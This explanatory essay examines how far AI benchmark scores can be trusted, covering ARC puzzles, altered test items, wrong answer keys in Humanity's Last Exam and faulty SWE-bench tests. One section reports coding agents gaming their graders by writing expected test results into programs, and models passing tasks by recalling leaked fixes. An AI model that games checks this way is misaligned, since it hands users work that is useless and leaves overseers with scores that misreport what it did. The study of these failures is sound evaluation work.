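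ARC Prize publishes training puzzles partly so that test-takers can learn the format, and using them is within the rules. *PotARCin* notes that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on these puzzles and that other leading models probably did too. Such training still complicates comparisons with people, most of whom had probably never seen an ARC puzzle before their study.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

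Beger and colleagues tried to find out how much a model depends on the usual digits. They replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, 2 with an ampersand, and so on, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation puzzles in each format:

| Test | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
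| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The average fell by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1, while repeated runs in the same format differed by about 4 points. The 8-point fall on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain because it amounts to nine or ten puzzles out of 120.

Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits by training on ARC puzzles. The models may also have used numerical shortcuts, such as writing the largest number in every cell, which don't work with symbols. A model could use these shortcuts without having seen ARC.

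Tokenisation is another possible cause. Language models read text in chunks called tokens. A digit in a grid often gets its own token, but neighbouring punctuation marks can merge into one, which makes it harder to tell where a cell ends. Researchers could check this by keeping the digits but changing which colours they stand for, such as using 3 for blue and 6 for red. The tokens would be much the same but ARC's usual code would no longer apply, so if scores still fell, familiarity with ARC or numerical shortcuts would be the likelier explanation.

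The experiment was preliminary and tested only one model, at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists verified scores of 86.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, so the model can do much better in other settings, where it might also handle symbols better. The puzzles were public, so the model may have memorised some solutions as grids of digits. If so, part of the drop would reflect lost recall, and the drop might be smaller on hidden puzzles. Nobody gave the symbol version to people, who would probably also do worse with punctuation than with coloured squares.

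Even with symbols in place of digits, GPT-5.2 solved 63% and 67% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on a single try. LeGris and colleagues showed crowd-workers puzzles from the same public set in colour, and the workers solved 47.8% on their first try. Familiarity with the digits therefore can't explain all of the model's lead, although memorised puzzles might still contribute.

### Rules for invented languages

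Researchers can also avoid familiar tests. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to language models and asked the models to use them, without giving examples. The title refers to the view that such models only recombine familiar patterns of words. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

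They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without step-by-step thinking, collecting 50 outputs for each rule. In one experiment, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When the task was to write an ordinary English story, rare pairs typically made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output. When the prompt described the listed pairs as the building blocks of a new language and the task was to write a story in that language, rare pairs made up 57%. GPT-4o was therefore doing more than repeating unusual strings from the prompt.

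The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented systems. For example, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one system and the future tense in the other. One version used letters and had about 15 constraints, and a second used mostly digits and punctuation and had about 17. Qwen3 with thinking sometimes matched the answer key exactly, which is hard to explain by familiar word patterns. All the models did worse on the second version, where Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. A score of 1 means the same mix of character sequences as the answer key.

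These tasks didn't come from an existing benchmark, so no model could have overfitted to their usual format. Performance still fell when the symbols were unfamiliar, and the models also tended to do worse on languages that split into more tokens. This makes it more plausible that GPT-5.2 would have lost points on the symbol puzzles even without training on ARC. The comparison is rough, because the version with digits and punctuation also had more rules to follow.

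Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show that models can follow such rules at all. A few exact translations are enough to show that, but not how reliably models do it. The researchers also note that similar models score highly on established benchmarks, and they suspect that some of those benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to. Poor results on the invented languages are weak evidence for this, because the study had no human participants and most people would struggle to apply 17 new rules at once.

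### Altered mathematics problems

The best-known test with altered items is *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated new versions from them. The models of the time usually scored lower on the new versions, and adding one clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. Many people took this as evidence that language models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

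*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and altered problems. Across the 14 small open models for which it lists both sets of results, the median drop was about 3 points, compared with about 6 in the original study. Gemma-7B fell from 50% to 26% in the original study but only from 48.0% to 47.7% in the repeat, while Phi-2's drop grew from 12 points to 20. A score on 100 problems has a standard error of up to 5 points, so many of the individual drops could be due to chance.

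*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems with seven kinds of change, each applied at increasing strength. Changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. Irrelevant context made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The weakness that drew much attention in 2024 has therefore largely disappeared in stronger models, at least for these changes to school-level problems.

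On harder problems, the effect of alterations varied by model and by type of change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways. Most of the closed commercial models lost little accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by an average of 52%. Two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, fell by 53% and 47%. All the models did fairly well when the researchers substituted words. The open-weight models did badly when the researchers distorted the order of the text or encoded it visually, and some scored 0% on certain versions.

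A distorted problem tests both whether a model can decode the text and whether it can do the mathematics. A model that solves the reworded version but fails the distorted one probably has trouble with decoding. Success on reworded problems is also limited evidence, because a model that remembers a problem may still recognise it when a few words change. Changing the numbers, and therefore the answer, is a better check for memorised answers.

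### Sixteen hundred new grid puzzles

Altered items still resemble the originals, so a more demanding check is to write new puzzles about the same concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that builds each puzzle from a layout, a selector and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle and some red cells, with a selector that picks out the objects inside the rectangle and an action that turns them green. A different selector, such as one for objects above a reference object, produces a puzzle about a different concept. The program can generate as many examples of each puzzle as needed.

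The resulting dataset has 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with three demonstrations and ten test inputs per puzzle. The researchers reviewed all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Eight open-weight models averaged 54% accuracy on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles.

The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so contamination may explain part of that gap. But the new puzzles may also be harder. In the original set, for example, the answer to a counting puzzle is usually a separate bar, while in the new set it is a bar or stripe drawn over the input grid. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, which suggests the old scores didn't depend on a few models having memorised the answers. Testing people on both sets would show whether the new puzzles are harder, and by how much.

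The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It got all ten right on 23.2% of the puzzles and at least one right on 93.2%. These figures can be compared with two extreme cases that have the same average:

| | At least one of ten right | All ten right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every grid has an independent 63.5% chance | over 99.9% | 1.1% |
| The model either masters a puzzle or fails it completely | 63.5% | 63.5% |
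| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |

If errors were independent, the chance of ten correct grids in a row would be 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%. The actual figure is about 20 times higher, so the model's successes cluster on particular puzzles. This clustering would occur if the model had found a rule that works for only some puzzles, but also if some puzzles were simply harder than others, so the figure doesn't show that the model found the intended rules.

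The model got some but not all of the grids right on 70% of the puzzles. Mistakes in applying the right rule could explain part of this. Suppose the model found the right rule for 70% of puzzles, got one grid in ten wrong on those, and got every grid wrong on the rest. It would get 63% of grids right and solve 24% of puzzles completely, close to the actual figures. But it would get at least one grid right on only 70% of puzzles, and the actual figure was 93%. So on many puzzles the model must have used a rule that worked only for some inputs, or found the right rule on some attempts and missed it on others.

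Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network of 18 million parameters only on the new puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77% right and solved 58% of the puzzles completely, beating every large model in the study. The higher score alone doesn't show that the network was the best at inferring rules from a few examples, because it received 24 demonstrations per puzzle rather than three.

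### What the models represent internally

The researchers also recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B, a long list of numbers, just after it had read the three demonstrations, and checked whether related puzzles produced similar states. In the layer where the effect was strongest, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that of a puzzle with a different operation in 73% of comparisons. Chance would give 50%. For puzzles about the same ConceptARC concept, the figure was 64.5%.

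Puzzles with the same operation often look alike, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only comparisons between visually similar puzzles. The figure fell only slightly, to 72%. Measurements of the grids' visual features alone gave 60%. The model therefore seems to represent something about the operation itself, across puzzles that differ in detail. This is evidence of abstraction, though the grouping does not follow the concepts the benchmark was built around. The researchers have not yet altered these internal states to see whether the model's answers change, so they don't know whether the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

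### Using the same rule in five ways

Someone who understands a puzzle's rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* tests this by asking models to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples follow it, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct output grid 84% to 89% of the time. These three models and two others each passed all five tasks on between 21% and 58% of the public puzzles, and on between 1% and 8% of 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote from scratch.

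Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks, since a model with an independent 80% chance on each would pass all five only 33% of the time. The new puzzles were also probably harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the output grid, but they did not measure how often people pass all five tasks. The low scores therefore don't show that models are worse at this than people.

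A smaller experiment helps to distinguish a poor grasp of the rule from unreliability. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. Giving it each of the five tasks once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it a single task five times did so in 20.2%. Varying the task revealed more failures, but repetition alone would have revealed most of the total. A person who understood a rule would also slip sometimes, and nobody has measured how often.

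## Wrong answer keys and graders that can be satisfied cheaply

Every score in the previous sections relied on a grader, and graders make mistakes. If a share *e* of a benchmark's answer keys is wrong, a solver who answers every question correctly scores 1 − *e*, or 94% when 6% of the keys are wrong. Any higher score must include some wrong answers that match the key.

If a share *e* of the answer keys are wrong, a system that solves a share *p* of the sound questions and matches a share *q* of the wrong keys scores (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*. To score 97% when *e* is 6%, it has to match at least half of the wrong keys, and more than half if it misses any sound questions. A system may match wrong keys because it memorised them from its training data, or because it made the same mistakes as the questions' authors, perhaps by relying on the same sources. It could also match some by luck, but a system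 that guesses often will also miss sound questions.

An invented comparison shows how this can affect a claim to have passed people:

| | Sound questions answered correctly | Wrong keys matched | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human experts | 98% | 0% | 92.1% |
| AI system | 96% | 60% | 93.8% |

The system appears to lead by almost 2 points, although it is 2 points behind on the questions with correct keys. If neither side had matched any wrong keys, both scores would have shrunk by the same 6% and the experts would have stayed ahead. People can also give the same wrong answer as the key, especially if it is a common misconception, but they are much less likely to have memorised that answer.

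### Finding faulty questions from patterns of answers

Errors are common even in popular benchmarks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) relabelled part of MMLU by hand and found errors in a non-negligible share of the questions. But few benchmark builders can afford to have experts recheck thousands of questions.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' results to decide which questions experts should check first. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that one number captures everything relevant about the model's ability, the chance of a correct answer is

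P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(*z* − *θ*)),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. Stronger models should then do better on every question, so results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated. A question that weak models tend to get right and strong models tend to get wrong breaks this pattern, and a wrong key is one possible reason.

For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers used results from 40 to 91 models to calculate how well the results on each question correlated with those on the others. Reviewers, most of them with relevant expertise, then checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. This is not the benchmark's overall error rate, because the method selected the questions most likely to be faulty.

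Some faults were in the questions. In a Thai exam, software misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. In a safety test, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored higher.

Other faults were in the grader. For one GSM8K question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The researchers reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid, 93% of which had grading problems of this sort. Such faults can distort rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after the benchmark was revised.

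If strong models have all memorised a wrong key, or all share its mistake, they will do well on that question and this method will miss the error, which matters for comparisons with people. The method can also flag a good question that tests a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using at least 60 models from ten or more organisations, since models with similar training tend to make similar errors.

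### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was especially vulnerable to wrong keys because of how its builders chose the questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors tested each question on leading models before submission, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Question writers could submit a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and 2,500 of them are in the public set.

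Removing the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose 1,000 draft questions include 50 with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, unless a model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers could have caught many of these, but the benchmark's builders did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

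*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a 2025 forum post, quotes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature. The audit found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Only five atoms of oganesson have been made, and chemists predict that it is a solid rather than a gas.

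The audit also found an error in the answer key that AI systems often repeat. The question asks how soon someone must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is within an hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the pharmacy standard requires immediate use. A slide presentation available online can give the impression that the one-hour limit applies. An AI research tool that repeats this error gets credit, and the correct answer is marked wrong.

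The benchmark's builders ran their own checks and estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, which accounts for much of the difference from FutureHouse's result. The builders note that a reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted, so disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. If all 15.4% were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%. The builders plan an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the limit that such errors impose.

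Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after. Across the full text-only set, their scores rose by about 8 to 12 points.

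Most of the errors had therefore made the models look worse than they were. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhai and colleagues used leading models to help find faults and suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrected answers may still be biased towards those that models were already giving.

### When tests decide whether code works

Programming benchmarks usually grade code by running it instead of comparing it with an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem that the project's developers later fixed. It then changes the code without seeing the tests that will decide its score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the change must make the tests that failed on the old code pass, without breaking those that already passed.

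These tests usually come from the developers who fixed the problem, and they wrote them to check their own solution. A different solution can work just as well and still fail. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

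| Fault | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---:|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the developers fixed three problems at once and wrote tests for all three, but the description covers only one.

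If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. But some models were passing tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth about 6 points. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that the model had memorized some of the project's later history.

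OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed them. The company concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and it stopped reporting them.

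Scores have continued to rise. *SWE-Bench*, a page of personal notes on the benchmark, reports a score of roughly 94% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by mid-2026. That is about 30 failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 52 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. It may have remembered some solutions, or guessed what the tests required from the project's conventions, which a skilled programmer could sometimes do too. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, but it is too high to come only from solving sound tasks.

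In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs SWE-bench Verified independently, labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, below the 16% implied by the 82 tasks in OpenAI's audit.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. By the lower count, 531 tasks were sound, but a pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers found this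 fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Code can pass incomplete tests by accident. Epoch AI points out that a change may fix the reported bug while adding a new one that no test covers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers may also reject code that passes.

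An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, can also exploit the grader, which checks for some sign that the task is done, such as a passed test. The agent may be able to produce that sign without doing the work, for example by writing a program that works only for the cases it expects the grader to check. Researchers call this reward hacking. Solution hacking at least gives a correct final answer, but reward hacking may produce work that is useless to anyone who needs more than a passed test.

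*EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often three commercial coding agents game the tests used to grade them. All three did so on some problems, including ones with clear instructions. The most direct method was writing the expected test results into the program instead of computing them. The agents did this 0% to 2.1% of the time in one group of results and 22% to 44% in another. The difference probably comes from the study's separation of clear problems from ambiguous ones, since ambiguous instructions give an agent more reason to work from the tests.

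More capable Anthropic reasoning models reward hacked less often, but the researchers could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks. A low rate on problems an agent can easily solve is weak evidence of what it will do when it gets stuck.

*SpecBench* (2026) proposes measuring reward hacking with two sets of tests for the same programming task. The gap is

Δ = pass rate on the validation tests − pass rate on the held-out tests.

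If a program passes 95% of the validation tests and 70% of the held-out ones, the gap, Δ, is 25 points. For every task, the researchers supply a solution that passes both sets, so a gap can't be due to held-out tests that are impossible to pass. A careless but honest programmer could still produce one by overlooking cases that only the held-out tests cover. The gap therefore measures how far the validation score overstates the program's quality, but doesn't show whether the agent was trying to game the validation tests.

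Weak graders are widespread. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found faults in the methods seven of them used to check whether an agent had succeeded. Applying its checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### Which way a fault moves the comparison

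Some faults lower AI scores and others raise them, and their effect on a comparison with people depends on whether they affect both sides equally:

| Fault | Usual effect on the AI score | Effect on a claim to exceed people |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong key that neither side matches | Lowers it | Slightly shrinks any real lead |
| A wrong key that the system has memorised | Raises it | Makes the claim look stronger than it is |
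| A grader that rejects correct answers because of their format | Lowers it | Makes the claim look weaker, if people's answers are not affected |
| Tests that demand unstated details | Lowers it, unless the system remembers the details | Can move it either way |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Raises it | Makes the claim look stronger, if people do the whole task |

Faults that only lower an AI's score can be large. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a finding that changes to websites broke the automatic checks in one part of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and led to a 28% underestimate of performance. If a system beats people despite such a fault, the evidence that it has the tested ability is stronger than its score suggests.

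Scores are harder to interpret when tests check for details missing from the task description. The developers' own fix for a SWE-bench task passes by design, but another competent engineer working only from the description would often fail such tests. A model that remembers the fix could outscore that engineer without being better at programming.

Removing the faulty items and rescoring both models and humans would help, but only if auditors look for items that accept bad answers as well as items that reject correct ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. It could easily have missed tests that accept bad work, because models are more likely to pass the tasks that use them.

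## How tests are built to resist shortcuts

Auditors can remove faulty items after a test is published. Designers can also try to build a test on which shortcuts don't work, but they first have to decide which ways of getting a high score shouldn't count. The ARC tests are based on Chollet's answer to that question in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

### Skill that developers can buy

As Chollet (2019) notes, developers can make a program skilled at a known task by writing a good strategy into it or training it on so many examples that almost every test item resembles one of them. Its score then doesn't show how well it handles anything new. A chess program trained on millions of games will beat a child who learned the rules last week, but the child has learned far more from each game.

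Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system knows before it starts learning a task. Experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond those in training.

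For one task and one course of training, the core of the formula is

*GD* / (*P* + *E*).

All three quantities are shares of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. *P* is the share the system has at the start, and *E* is the share it gets from training, counting anything it has to be shown again. *GD* is the share missing from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. (Chollet describes *GD* as the share that this program explains, but the formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.) The full formula averages over courses of training and tasks, giving more weight to tasks that matter more.

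Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task with a *GD* of 0.4:

| System | Priors (*P*) | Experience (*E*) | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.20 |

A test that counted only experience would rank C above B as a learner, but the formula rates them equally because C's developers built in what B had to learn.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for a task. Chollet instead uses it as a guide for building tests. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and developers should not be able to raise the score with unlimited training. Test designers should also list the knowledge the test assumes, which people and machines should both have.

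*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue critical of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That is enough to justify a test of efficient learning, though a top score wouldn't show that a system is intelligent in every sense.

Chollet also listed weaknesses in the original ARC. He had not measured the generalisation difficulty of its puzzles, some puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and the test scored answers only as right or wrong. He suggested an interactive version, in which the solver could ask for new inputs to the same puzzle and get feedback on each answer. The score would depend on how much feedback the solver needed to answer reliably.

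### How ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is interactive too, though its players explore games instead of asking for more examples. ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer writes a description of a game for colleagues to review, then builds a prototype for them to play, and then the studio tests it on members of the public.

The games must rely only on core knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers also exclude recognisable pictures, such as keys or flowers, and keep the games' working titles private because a title might reveal the goal. These rules are meant to stop a model from scoring well through general knowledge, such as what keys do in video games, which it could have picked up from its training text. The rules can't remove everything familiar. In ls20, the preview game with the row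 of purple dots, an experienced player might quickly guess that the dots are an energy supply, and so might a model trained on text about thousands of games.

Each game must also differ from the others, so that a strategy learned on one doesn't solve the next. The studio checks whether a single program that solves two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

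This check is more lenient than it sounds and mainly excludes near-copies. Suppose the shortest programs for two games have 200 and 150 lines. The pair would fail only if a program of at most 175 lines could solve both games, but solving the first game alone takes at least 200. The pair would therefore pass however much the games had in common. Programs that people write are rarely the shortest possible, so the studio might also catch some pairs that aren't near-copies.

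The studio checks for lucky guessing by running programs that choose actions at random for up to a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. Another program maps the states a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win a level, which must be no more than 1 in 10,000 tries. First levels can be easier. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. But a more systematic search may still win games that random play does not.

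Each game is then tested on ten people, at least two of whom must finish the whole game. This is meant to exclude broken or impossible games, on which a low AI score would be uninformative. If too few people finish, the staff watch replays to see where players got stuck, and the developer revises the game. These revisions gradually fit the games to human intuition. The developer is likely to clarify a cue that people overlook, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes no such revision for cues that only models overlook.

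### Public and withheld games

ARC Prize divides the finished ARC-AGI-3 games into three sets. It published 25 to show what the test is like, and keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and 55 fully private for the annual competition. Most of the games are therefore hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

Withholding the grid puzzles could not stop developers from training on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this. A model invents puzzles like the public ones and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles. If the hidden puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, the model will have practised on puzzles similar to nearly all of them.

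ARC Prize therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It also keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

Developers can still train models on games similar to those in the test. The technical report describes the grid, the actions and the permitted concepts in enough detail for a developer to commission thousands of such games. ARC Prize keeps systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard and can reject a custom harness, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data for this kind of preparation. ARC Prize also acknowledges a small risk of leakage, because the semi-private games pass through the developer's servers during a test.

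### Why actions count

Counting actions in the score is meant to penalize blind search. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on a competition that used three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried those more often. It finished 18 levels in about 256,000 actions and scored 12.6%. Fluxonian, which used a language model, finished five levels in about 12,000 actions and scored 8.0%. Counting actions narrowed the gap between them, but the search-based system still won.

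ARC Prize has since made search much less rewarding. It squares the efficiency ratio and stops a model that has used five times the baseline's actions on a level. The technical report calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible, because a model that slow could earn at most 4% for that level. But if the cutoff ends the whole game, a model that reaches it on level 3 can't earn credit for levels 4 to 6, even if it could have finished them quickly. Those levels carry 71% of the score in a six-level game.

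The larger weakness is that an action count covers only what a system does during the game. In Chollet's terms, it measures part of *E* and none of *P*. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need few actions because it already knows what to look for, much as system C needed less experience than B. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, so a comparison can be fair even if the model has priors, as long as we know roughly how closely its training resembled the test. Developers seldom publish enough to judge that.

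The designers had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, even on games that AI could finish. After testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize wrote that this expectation was wrong. Once a leading model infers how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as people do, so its score depends mostly on whether it infers how the game works at all.

### What happens when designers choose items that models fail

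Some designers keep only items that current models fail, as the builders of Humanity's Last Exam did with short-answer questions. This has a practical advantage, which Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express as a formula for how well an item separates leading models:

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

Here *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading models, and *z* is how much the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty and capability match. An item that every leading model solves gives little information about which is best, so designers look for harder items.

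Keeping only the test items that a current model fails exaggerates the difference between people and AI. Suppose designers write 1,000 puzzles, all of which people can solve. The current model solves 800, and the designers keep the 200 it failed. Sixty of those are puzzles the model gets right half the time, so it would solve about 30 of them on a second attempt. If the next model solves the same 800 puzzles and half of the other 200, it scores 90% on the full set but 50% on the final test, while people score 100% on both.

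| | All 1,000 puzzles | The 200 that designers kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| Old model, first run | 80% | 0% |
| Old model, second run | about 80% | about 15% |
| New model | 90% | 50% |

The old model trails people by 100 points on the published test, but by 20 across all the puzzles. The new model seems to gain 50 points, but it has improved by 10. Running the old model again would raise its score by 15 points without any improvement. Someone who took the first result as proof that AI can't reason, and the later one as proof of a sudden leap, would overestimate both the gap and the progress.

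Progress can be faster still when many failures share a cause. If 150 of the 200 puzzles required a model to remember a long sequence of moves, a real improvement in memory alone could raise its score from 0% to 75%.

ARC Prize aims each ARC test at what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, so it looks for kinds of task on which people still do much better. Its published screening of ARC-AGI-3 games relies on people and random play, and it does not report dropping games because leading models solved them. Even so, the launch figures of 100% for people and 0.26% for AI come from an area where the designers expected AI to do badly, so they do not measure an average gap across reasoning tasks.

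Scores on both current ARC tests have risen quickly. Chollet and colleagues report that the best competition score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% this year. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56% in the first ARC-AGI-3 competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that ran without internet access on limited hardware. It scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards.

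Selection is only one possible reason for such increases. Models have improved greatly, and developers have had time to prepare for the tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness also caused some of the low early scores. Frieder attributes the system's results to many separate choices in design and training, which counts against the idea that it lacked just one skill. Researchers could estimate the effect of selection by testing old and new models on items that nobody chose for being hard for either.

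### Other designs and their costs

Testers can rule out memorised answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark published in 2025, uses questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems submit their forecasts. The testers then have to wait for the events. They also need many questions, because an event that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen about three times in ten. Once the answers are public, a later model may have read them, so testers need new questions for each generation of models. A system can still take a shortcut by copying the odds from a prediction market.

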